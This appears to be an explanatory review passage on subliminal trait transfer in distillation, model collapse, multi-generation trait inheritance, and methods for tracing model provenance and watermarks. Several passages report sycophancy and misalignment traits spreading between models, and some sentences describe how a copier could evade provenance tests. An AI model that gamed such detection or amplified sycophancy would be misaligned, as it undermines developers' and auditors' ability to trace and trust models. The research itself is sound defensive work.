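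These figures are averages over the whole training run, so they would make a method that only delayed the trait look more effective than it was. In the example the paper plots, though, the preference stayed closer to the control's throughout.

Accuracy on school math problems rose by an average of 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training, but Llama lost 7.3 points. Each training step needs an extra run of the starting model to compute its probabilities. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the student's layers worked less consistently, and stopping training early did not prevent the transfer.

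Liminal training also worked on a visible trait that passed between model families. GPT-4.1 nano solved mathematics problems in French, and a small Qwen model trained on the solutions. After ordinary training, the student answered English questions in French 74.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the run. With liminal training the rate was 5.5 per cent, the same as before training, but accuracy in mathematics was only 51.8 per cent, compared with 59.1 per cent after ordinary training. Applying the penalty only during the first pass gave a better balance, with 7.3 per cent French and 56.4 per cent accuracy.

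Liminal training cut the trait by more than 90 per cent on number lists, which the simple dilution model does not fully explain. In that model, a constant penalty of weight λ has the same effect as diluting the teacher's share to 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 would halve the trait. Liminal training achieved a larger cut even though its penalty fades away, and Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why.

Feng and colleagues' penalty on large changes to the weights increased transfer in one rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists, raising the share of answers naming the cat from zero to about 80 per cent. Liminal training penalises changes in the student's predictions on the lists, which may be why it reduces transfer. But the mitigation study used a single learning rate, and the method needs testing at the rates that make transfer strongest before anyone relies on it.

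It is also untested against misalignment, the most worrying trait, because Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to pass that trait on in their models but could not do so reliably.

### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output raises a separate problem called model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define it as the decline in a generative model's performance as successive generations train on more and more synthetic data. Common patterns become more common, rare ones disappear, and the text grows repetitive.

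The simplest example replaces the language model with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each round draws 100 samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The new variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent a round:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t\sigma_0^2,\qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

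After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37 per cent of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical run ends near 13 per cent.

Keeping the original data stops the decline. If every round fits the curve to the 100 original observations together with 100 new samples, the expected variance levels off at about 99.7 per cent of the original sample's. Developers who kept the human text can train on it again, so Xie and Hu's description of collapse as nearly impossible to reverse applies only to those who have just the collapsed model and its output. Actual training sets also usually contain a lot of human text. For example, models wrote only 30 per cent of Nemotron-CC's tokens.

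Inheriting a trait is different from losing variety. In the example, a trait resembles the mean, which each new curve copies from the last. Chance moves the mean a little every round, but its expected value stays the same. A model could inherit a strong political lean and still write sentences as varied as the earlier model's.

Collapse can even remove a trait. If a model shows a habit in 1 per cent of its answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that a sample of 100 answers contains no example of it. The next model then has nothing to copy, though subliminal learning might still pass the habit on. To notice both spreading traits and the loss of rare knowledge, a developer may therefore need to test for traits as well as measure the variety of a model's output.

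### Following a trait through several generations

Few experiments follow a trait for more than one round of training. In the most direct one on subliminal learning, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned the first teacher on 90 examples that named the owl, then had it continue lists of numbers. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on those lists and then wrote lists for the next copy, and so on.

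There were three such chains. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent after one round of number training and to 21.1 per cent by the tenth generation. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers. From the first student to the tenth, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value per round on average, and the decline slowed toward the end. Ten rounds are too few to show whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

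These cases are favourable because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers for the large share of their lists that passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher mostly answered in words instead of numbers, so few of its lists passed and the trait disappeared.

The trait could also persist without appearing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, none of the tenth-generation students' 180 answers mentioned owls, though their activations were still shifted in the same direction as the first teachers'. Adding a student's shift to the original Qwen's activations made it mention owls in 18.9 per cent of answers under the same conditions. An evaluator who tested only the students' answers without the prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone. The experiment doesn't show whether a model in this state could still pass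 the trait on.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits grow stronger when each model trains on its predecessor's answers. It covered seven traits that were visible in the training text, including misalignment, sycophancy and a superstitious optimism. When every round started again from the same original model, traits mostly weakened or stayed level, and one held for 20 rounds. Of 270 runs that used free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 showed a clear increase.

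The increases in the answer experiments were also hard to reproduce. The team repeated one case of growing optimism ten times with different random seeds, and it never recurred, while a case of growing sycophancy recurred five times. When the team also retrained the first model, none of the increases came back. Stronger traits usually came with worse writing, and one very "lucky" model produced almost nothing but emojis.

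Preference training was the exception. Each round continued from the previous model's weights, and the model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. Starting each round from the original model prevented nearly all of this growth. A developer who keeps updating one model on users' ratings may face a similar risk, because users tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI's goblins may be a milder case of such growth.

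Social bias can grow over several rounds too. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, then on its own biographies for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after reading three real ones. The table gives an index of the gap between men and women in how well the model identified their professions (lower is better) and the model's score on a four-option general-knowledge exam.

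| Round | Gap, continued biographies | Exam score | Gap, whole biographies | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.18 | 42.14% | 13.18 | 42.14% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97% | 16.36 | 40.55% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54% | 18.82 | 38.80% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54% | 15.64 | 29.23% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82% | 13.93 | 26.85% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08% | 13.45 | 24.63% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the exam score hardly moved. The evidence from later rounds is weaker, because the exam score fell steadily, and in the second version it ended at the level of guessing while the gap returned almost to where it began. They also cite the model's improving ability to predict text, but they measured it on each round's own training data, which may simply have become more predictable.

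They report that the bias also grew when each round restarted from an earlier model, so the remedy that worked for Roe and colleagues may not work for every trait. Roe and colleagues had to plant their traits, whereas the link between gender and profession was already in Qwen and in the biographies it learned from. Both teams replaced the previous round's data instead of adding to it, so their results are a poor guide for developers who keep their human text. Vo and colleagues also leave open the question of mixed sources, and they tracked only a harmless preference. Misalignment hidden in unrelated data has not yet had a comparable test over many generations.

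## Testing whether one model descends from another

The researchers who studied inherited traits knew each student's teacher because they had trained both models. Someone who finds a dangerous trait in a released model usually has to work out which other models might share it. Companies need the same information when they suspect a competitor has copied a model against its licence. The methods they can use depend on whether they can see both models' weights, only the models' answers, or the record of how one of them was trained. Most methods look for a fingerprint, a pattern that arises in training without anyone planting it, and most detect descent only when one model's weights were derived from the other's.

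### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so simply comparing two models' weights will often reveal a copy. But a copy is easy to disguise, because the order of a language model's hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two units together with all their connections changes the list of weights without changing the model's answers.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a comparison that this disguise doesn't affect. It relies on the fact that most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the activations it received. Part of the correction comes from two tables of weights. W<sub>in</sub> turns the activations into a longer list of hidden units, and W<sub>out</sub> turns that list back into activations. The tester first multiplies the two tables:

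$$M=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$$

Reordering the hidden units with a permutation P changes the tables to PW<sub>in</sub> and W<sub>out</sub>Pᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the product M stays the same.

The tester then removes what unrelated models have in common. In trained models, M tends to have unusually large values of the same sign along its diagonal, whoever trained the model. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry:

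$$R=M-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. Suppose two unrelated models have these products:

$$M_A=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\0&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}-3&0\\1&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Written as lists of four numbers, they have a cosine similarity of 18/19, or about 0.95, which suggests that they are closely related. After the subtraction, each list has a single 1 left, in a different place, so the similarity is zero. The example exaggerates the benefit. In the small language models that Thakur and Khoury trained, the subtraction reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

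Finally, the tester scales each R to length one, compares every block of one model with every block of the other, and finds the pairing of blocks with the highest total similarity. The score is the average similarity over those pairs, which is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The tester also scores the original model against several models known to be independent, and counts the suspect as a relative only if its score is higher than all of theirs.

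Thakur and Khoury tried this on language models with about 30 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely, and pruning means setting some of them to zero.

| Relation to the original model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Copy with a LoRA change merged in | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.980 | 0.980 |
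| Copy with 30 to 70% of weights pruned | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Student distilled from fresh weights | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independent model | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004, so the two groups were far apart, though the results come from only three original models. The gap was also wide among public models compared with Meta's Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's chat version scored 0.995, the chatbot Vicuna scored 0.996, and Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same layout scored 0.0004 or less.

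If a suspect model beats seven independent models, the formal p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated) is at best one in eight. A lower p-value would require more independent models with the same layout, but many layouts have few such models. The case for Vicuna's ancestry therefore depends on the size of the gap.

The distilled students scored near zero even though distillation had made their predictions more like the teacher's. So the method detects when a model is built from another model's weights, but not when it is trained on another model's outputs. Vicuna descends from other models in both ways, because its makers fine-tuned a Llama model on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT. Its score of 0.996 reflects the Llama weights and doesn't show the training on ChatGPT's outputs.

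The comparison requires both models' weights, and the models must have the same number of layers and the same width. It also can't show which of two related models came first. Someone who knows the method could try to train the similarity away. In a small test network, Thakur and Khoury could reduce a copy's similarity to the threshold with a 1.5 per cent loss of performance, so a determined copier might escape detection without making the model much worse. Outsiders can't use the method on Claude or GPT because their developers don't release the weights.

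### Comparing the answers

A fine-tuned copy also tends to continue a text the way its parent would, and anyone who can send prompts to both models can check this. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send both models the same short random prompts and count how often their most likely next tokens match. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to" because almost every model would continue them the same way.

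No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because unrelated models often agree too. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with several control models they believe are unrelated to it. They conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

Here is an invented example. On 500 prompts, a suspect agrees with the candidate parent 250 times and with an unrelated control 200 times. The two rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and their average is 0.45. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

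$$z=\frac{0.50-0.40}{\sqrt{0.45\times0.55\times\left(\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}\right)}}\approx 3.2$$

If the suspect's true rate of agreement were the same with both models, a z of at least 3.2 would occur by chance about 7 times in 10,000 (a one-sided p-value of 0.0007). But a tester who tries 20 candidates has 20 chances to find a match by chance. The usual correction multiplies the p-value by 20, giving about 0.015, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The formula treats the two counts as independent, although both come from the same prompts. A paired test would be more accurate and would usually give a smaller p-value.

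The result depends heavily on the control. In the next table, the suspect agrees with the candidate 250 times in every row, and only the control changes.

| Agreement with the control | z | One-sided p-value | Corrected for 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 of 500 | 5.8 | 0.000000004 | 0.00000007 |
| 200 of 500 | 3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.015 |
| 240 of 500 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 1 |

An old, weak control trained on very different text would make almost any modern candidate look like the parent. A control trained on a similar crawl is fairer because it shows how much agreement the crawl alone can produce. A control that is secretly related to the suspect can hide a true parent. Using more prompts doesn't correct for a badly chosen control. It makes the p-value smaller, but that rules out only luck, and the agreement could still come from shared training data.

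Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the parent-child pairs it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real pairs.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how misleading such comparisons can be when models share data. They gave 32 models the openings of 250 sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each opening. To measure the similarity of two models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list, then averaged the result over the prompts. Some tokens are common whatever the prompt, so they also compared lists from different prompts and subtracted that similarity.

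| Relationship | Similarity | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base model | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their training data were more alike than models that shared weights. Each of the top two rows averages only three pairs, but Wu and colleagues found similarly high scores among models that three organisations had trained on the same public collection of text. One of those models had a fundamentally different internal design. A high score therefore shows that two models share weights or training data, but not which.

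Wu and colleagues also used the scores to look for the base models of five students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Among 33 candidates, the correct base model ranked first for one student and second for the other four. In those four cases, the top candidate was usually a close relative of the base model, such as the chat version made from the same weights. The scores are precise enough to choose models for closer study, but not to support an accusation.

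### Shared mistakes and long lists of suspects

Scholars of old manuscripts work out which copy a scribe worked from by looking at the variants that two copies share. *STEMMA* applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The candidate parent answers 3,000 exam questions, each with the options in four different orders. The software keeps questions on which the parent reliably and confidently picks the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does. The suspected descendant then answers the best 40, again with the options in four orders, and its score is the share of its 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistakes.

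Choosing the questions carefully makes a large difference. The chat version made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the independently trained Qwen3 1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched the original on 32 and Qwen3 1.7B on 21.

The researchers then compared 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. At a threshold that wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, *STEMMA* detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs, compared with 19.4 per cent for Nikolić and colleagues' method. Much of that gap arose because base models received plain text while most assistants received the same words in a chat format, which can change the next token without changing the model's choice of answer. When every model received plain text, Nikolić and colleagues' method was slightly better at ranking related pairs above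 unrelated ones.

This benchmark also defines kinship by weights. It includes a Mistral model fine-tuned on reasoning from one of R1's students and counts it as a relative of Mistral, so a method that matched it with its teacher instead would lose points. Building a fingerprint also requires the parent's probabilities. A copier who knew which exam the questions came from could train the suspect model to answer them differently.

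Even a test with a false-match rate of 1 per cent can mislead an investigator who has many candidates. If the errors are independent, comparing one suspect with 20 unrelated models gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by examining the whole list of candidates together.

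Their software measures the distance between the suspect's and each candidate's responses to many prompts. It then shuffles the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, to estimate how close the closest candidate would come by chance. If the real closest candidate stands out from at least 95 per cent of the shuffles, the software moves it to a set of likely ancestors and repeats the procedure with the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

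Qiu and colleagues used 455 public models with up to 3 billion weights. When a list of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average. Accuracy levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on how many ancestors the list contained.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough prompts, the set will include every true ancestor at least 95 per cent of the time. An accused company would care more about whether the set could also include an unrelated model. They rule this out by assuming that every true ancestor is clearly closer to the suspect than any unrelated model is. Wu and colleagues' models with identical training data suggest that this assumption can fail.

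### Using the order of the training data

Two developers may train on the same pages, but they are very unlikely to use them in the same order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether one model descends from another. A palimpsest is a parchment scraped clean and written on again, with traces of the old writing still visible. A language model's memory of its training text fades in a similar way as training continues, so it predicts passages from late in training slightly better than passages from early on. Its fine-tuned copies keep some of this pattern.

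The tester samples passages x<sub>i</sub> from the parent's training data and notes the position t<sub>i</sub> at which each appeared. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the tester subtracts the log-probability that an independent reference model gives to the passage:

$$a_i=\log p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)-\log p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)$$

The test statistic is the rank correlation between a<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>i</sub>, which is positive if the suspect predicts later passages better. If the parent's developer shuffled the data at random, an independently trained model will predict later passages better only by chance, even if it was trained on the same text. The tester can therefore calculate how large a correlation chance would produce, without guessing which control models are fair. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the need for such a guess as a weakness of comparing answers,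 because they found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many passages. For example, with a correlation of 0.02 and 100,000 passages, the statistic is about 0.02 × √100,000, or 6.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about one in 10 billion.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo and got p-values of 10<sup>-8</sup> or less for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also exposed a labelling error in a widely used Pythia model. The documentation lists its training data as the version without duplicates, but the model's predictions followed the order of the version with duplicates,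 with a p-value of about 10<sup>-60</sup>.

The main obstacle is getting the ordered training record, which the developers of most commercial models keep private. A developer could run the test internally or disclose the order of a small part of the data, such as the Wikipedia pages. The tester also needs the suspect model's probabilities for the passages. If a company sells access only to the model's text output, the tester can estimate these probabilities roughly by sampling repeatedly. In one trial with OLMo, sampling a single token for each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016.

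Another variant needs only text generated by the suspect model. One version counts how often short phrases in that text match phrases from each stage of the parent's training. With an unmodified Pythia model, this version needed more than a million tokens to bring the typical p-value below 0.05. A second version retrains copies of the parent on the last part of its data in new orders, then checks whether the original parent predicts the suspect's text unusually well compared with the copies. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. But retraining is expensive, and in small models the method stopped working after the copier had fine-tuned on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of data.

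Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the method on models that had inherited weights. In principle, it could also detect a model trained on the parent's outputs, because such a model is not independent of the parent's training. That signal would probably be much weaker, and they didn't measure it. A significant result is therefore excellent evidence that two models are connected, but it doesn't by itself show that weights were copied.

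### Naming a student's teacher

Detecting descent from outputs requires finding traces of one model's text in another model's behaviour. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained "student" copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on text from five larger "teacher" models and tried to identify each student's teacher. The obvious methods failed because the students' answers were not reliably closest to their own teacher's, and the teachers did not reliably assign the highest probability to their own students' text.

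Grammar worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as adjective, noun, preposition and noun. A classifier learned which sequences each of five teachers used most, then had to match the students to their teachers. Across seven sets of tasks, it was right 51 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This shows that students pick up sentence structure from their teachers, but an accusation based on it would often be wrong. The classifier also had to choose one of the five even if none of them was the teacher.

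*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for a tester who has the student's weights and can send inputs to the teacher. The method creates artificial inputs, so the tester doesn't need the original training data, and uses them to calculate whether the student learned from that teacher. It improved detection accuracy over the best earlier methods by 59.6 and 71.2 per cent on two image-recognition benchmarks and by 20 per cent for image generators. Shi and colleagues did not test it on language models.

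The best results for language models come from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They measure how much the student improved at predicting each candidate teacher's text, compared with an earlier version of the student. If ℓ is the average loss per token and y<sub>k</sub> is text written by candidate k, the score is

$$s_k=\ell_{\text{earlier version}}(y_k)-\ell_{\text{student}}(y_k)$$

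These made-up numbers show why the earlier version matters:

| Text written by | Earlier version's loss | Student's loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Candidate B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Training improved the student's predictions more on A's text than on B's, which points to A as the teacher. Looking only at the trained student would suggest B, because it predicts B's text better, but B's text was already easier to predict before training.

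Rawat and colleagues distilled four small models from three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved on at least one measure of ability. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, even though its prompts and the training prompts came from different datasets. In one experiment, it could identify the teacher after the student had trained on 32 examples. It also identified R1 from ten candidates for all seven public students of R1 that they tested, including six from DeepSeek.

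Those results depended on R1's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero. This seriously limits the method, because many companies hide their models' full reasoning or show customers only a summary. The method also struggled when a Llama teacher was instructed to write its answers in a specialised format unknown to the tester, identifying the teacher for only two of four students. This rose to three when the researchers first showed the candidate teachers a few of the student's own answers.

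The method is much less reliable when the true teacher may be missing from the list. In that case, Rawat and colleagues report distillation only if the gap between the two highest scores exceeds a threshold, which they set using models whose history they know. This test was right in 82.9 per cent of cases when the student was new but its teacher had appeared among those models. When the teacher was also new, it was right in 60.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

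The drop occurs because the size of the gap depends strongly on the teacher. The gaps were large for the two teachers that reasoned at length, but so small for Llama 3.3 70B that a stricter statistical test confirmed only one of its seven students. When the threshold came from other teachers and the true teacher was absent from the list, the test wrongly named another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. Someone investigating an undisclosed teacher may well face both conditions.

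Rawat and colleagues use unusual typographic characters as a supporting clue that a model was trained on the answers of OpenAI's o1. o1 uses these characters more than other models do, and its students predict its text less well once the characters are converted to plain codes. The conversion raised the average loss of four students by 0.057 to 0.073, after adjusting for the earlier version. The increase was near zero for most models with no known connection to o1, but it reached 0.037 for one of Google's Gemma 3 models.

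### Direct distillation or text from the web

A high score from Rawat and colleagues' method, like a similar writing style, could come from another model's answers that the developer collected or from AI-written pages in its web crawl. Rawat and colleagues' case studies show how hard it is to tell these two causes apart.

A comparison of Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version put DeepSeek's R1 first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin. The dates fit, since the preview appeared in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the finished QwQ in March. Four months is also a short time for web pages to change a model's behavior, so deliberate use of R1's reasoning is more plausible. But Alibaba could have taken that reasoning from public datasets without sending DeepSeek any prompts. If QwQ did learn from R1, then Olmo 3, whose developers used QwQ's reasoning, also descends indirectly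 from R1.

For R1 itself, Rawat and colleagues had to use a much smaller and older DeepSeek model as the earlier version. Among the candidate teachers, o1 and the QwQ preview scored near the top. Because so much training separates the two DeepSeek models, these scores could reflect deliberate distillation (which DeepSeek denies), the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek has acknowledged in its web data, or a general improvement at mathematics. Rawat and colleagues call these case studies preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

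Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1. R1's Llama student matched V3's most common first token on 79 per cent of prompts, compared with 69 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, so distillation seems to have moved it toward DeepSeek. But two Qwen3 models matched it on 86 per cent, more than any of R1's students. As a group, the students were not significantly closer to V3 than the other models were (p = 0.13). Wu and colleagues suspect that Chinese laboratories use similar training data.

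A positive result is weaker evidence of direct distillation if the test is also often positive for models that only picked up the teacher's text from the web. Suppose it is positive for 90 per cent of directly distilled models and 60 per cent of these other models. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a positive result raises the probability of direct distillation only from 50 to 60 per cent. The rate for the other models is invented, and none of these studies measured it. Researchers could measure it by running the test on models trained on crawled pages with a known amount of the teacher's text.

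Checkpoints from different stages of training would narrow the possibilities. As with a political lean, an improvement that appears only during fine-tuning suggests that the student was trained on a collection of the teacher's answers. An improvement already present in the base model could come from web pages or from synthetic data added to pretraining. Testers could also look for kinds of text that people rarely post online, such as long records of a model using software tools, or for habits of a teacher released after the student's last web crawl.

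Some cases would remain impossible to decide from the model alone, because the same answers, used in the same way, produce the same student whether they came from a paid account or a public web page. Only outside evidence, such as account logs or the developer's own data records, could show where the answers came from.

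## Tracing a trait to its source: marked outputs, data searches and records

Suppose account logs prove that model B was trained on model A's answers, and both models recommend lower salaries for women. B could still have learned the bias from web pages in its pretraining, or from human-written examples in the same fine-tuning set. To show that the bias came from A, an investigator has to find out whether B would have had it without A's answers.

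### What would count as proof

A strong case starts by measuring the trait in the teacher, A, on prompts like those B's developer sent. It also needs a control student with the same starting weights, prompts, training settings and amount of text as B, but trained on answers from people or from a model that lacks the trait. The trait should get stronger as A's share of the training text rises.

In an invented example, A shows the bias in 40 per cent of tests, B in 30 per cent and the control student in 24 per cent. Comparing only A and B would suggest that B inherited most of its bias from A. But the control student shows 24 points of bias without A's answers, so those answers added only about 6 points to B's. Even that difference could be chance unless several students of each kind give similar results.

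The control model also needs to be fine-tuned, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The cleanest control is trained on outputs from the same teacher with only the trait removed. Blank and colleagues came close to this when they had the teacher write its number lists without the steering vector for an animal preference and kept everything else the same.

The dose effect need not be a straight line, so finding no effect at one low dose doesn't rule out inheritance.

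Few people can run the whole test. B's developer can train the control student, and A's developer can make a version of A without the trait, but a single company can do both only if it distils its own models.

### Marks in a teacher's text

A watermark can show that a student was trained on a teacher's text. It has an advantage over a fingerprint because the teacher's owner put it there and so knows which pattern to look for.

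One common method uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a "green" part of the vocabulary, which changes at every step. The software then adds a fixed amount δ to the raw score of each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e<sup>δ</sup>. If green tokens would together have had a probability of 0.25, and δ is 3, their new probability is

$$\frac{0.25\,e^{3}}{0.25\,e^{3}+0.75}\approx 0.87$$

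If the context leaves only one sensible token and it isn't green, the mark has little effect. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 0.001, the mark would raise it only to 0.02. Text that must be exact, such as code, therefore carries a weaker mark than ordinary prose.

SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024, can instead leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace the random numbers used to choose between tokens. It draws several candidate tokens, gives each a number computed from the key and the preceding tokens, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced that new Claude models would use a version of this method to comply with the EU's AI Act. The announcement covers identifying text that Claude wrote but doesn't mention tracing models trained on that text.

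*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student model can pick up such a mark, an effect the researchers call radioactivity. They had Meta's Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on sets in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the text was marked.

Running the usual watermark detector on the student's answers worked poorly because the trace was so faint. The researchers therefore fed marked text to the student and counted how often it predicted a green token. Green tokens made up a quarter of the vocabulary, so a model that had never trained on marked text should predict one about 25 per cent of the time. Over 225,000 predictions, the standard error is

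$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{225{,}000}}\approx 0.0009$$

A share of 25.4 per cent would be 4.4 standard errors too high, which would happen by chance about six times in a million.

The test gave a p-value below 10<sup>-5</sup> when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning text was marked, even though the testers used none of the student's training text. When they could see only the student's written answers, not its predictions, they needed about 10 per cent of the text to be marked. One per cent was enough if the teacher's owner had kept the answers it sent to the student's developer.

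The test can also give false positives. The text fed to the student is marked, and models often repeat phrases from their prompts, so a model that never trained on marked text can seem to carry the mark. Without a correction, the average p-value for such models was below 10<sup>-30</sup> when the testers could see only written answers. Sander and colleagues corrected for this by counting each combination of tokens once and skipping those already in the prompt, which raised the average to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened a real trace but did not erase it, raising the p-value from about 10<sup>-15</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup>. Rewriting the teacher's text before training should also weaken the trace.

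Later work extended the result to reasoning and to the kind of watermark now in commercial use. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 to generate solutions to mathematics problems, either with one of three watermarks, including SynthID, or with none. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model, the student, on each set of solutions. All three watermarks passed to the students, even when every student received the same amount of text. For TextSeal, the team's own watermark, the p-value was about 10<sup>-110</sup>.

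Student models trained on marked solutions did about as well at mathematics as the one trained on unmarked solutions, scoring between 75.2 and 79.9 per cent on a school-level test, compared with 75.5 per cent. A developer would therefore probably not notice the mark from a student's results. Conditions favoured detection, though, because all the fine-tuning text was marked and the testers had both the key and the exact solutions used in training.

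A watermark can also be designed so that student models learn it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for the unknown student to decide how much to raise or lower each token's score. If q is the stand-in's probability for a token and G is its total probability for all green tokens, the change is proportional to q(1 − G) for a green token and −qG for any other. For example, if the only green tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, G is 0.7 and their boosts are 0.18 and 0.03 before scaling. The older method would raise both equally. With the teacher's accuracy in mathematics held equal, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, which would still be weak support for an accusation against one of many possible students.

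The watermarks on commercial models are harder to assess. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out that companies keep their keys and settings secret, so outsiders can test only the published method. When the researchers applied that method to two open models, detection on code was close to chance. According to Anthropic, much of what Chinese companies collected from Claude was programming work, so such a watermark may be of little help there.

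People will also publish marked text on the web, where crawlers will collect it. If every customer's answers carry the same mark, finding it in a student model can't show whether the developer bought the answers or crawled them. Nemecek and colleagues note that a separate key for each customer could show this, but Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person or organisation.

A watermark also does not show where a particular trait came from, because a student model can learn the watermark from Claude's text and a political lean from newspapers.

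### Marks in a teacher's scores

Some developers use a teacher only to grade the student's own answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. None of the teacher's text then enters the training data, so a text watermark can't reveal the teacher's role. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put the watermark in the scores instead.

Their grader favours one of two equally acceptable ways of answering, such as one style of quotation mark over another, or a top-down solution over a bottom-up one. If an answer is good enough, the grader adds 5 per cent of the scoring scale for the favoured choice and subtracts 5 per cent for the other. Reinforcement learning then repeatedly rewards the favoured choice.

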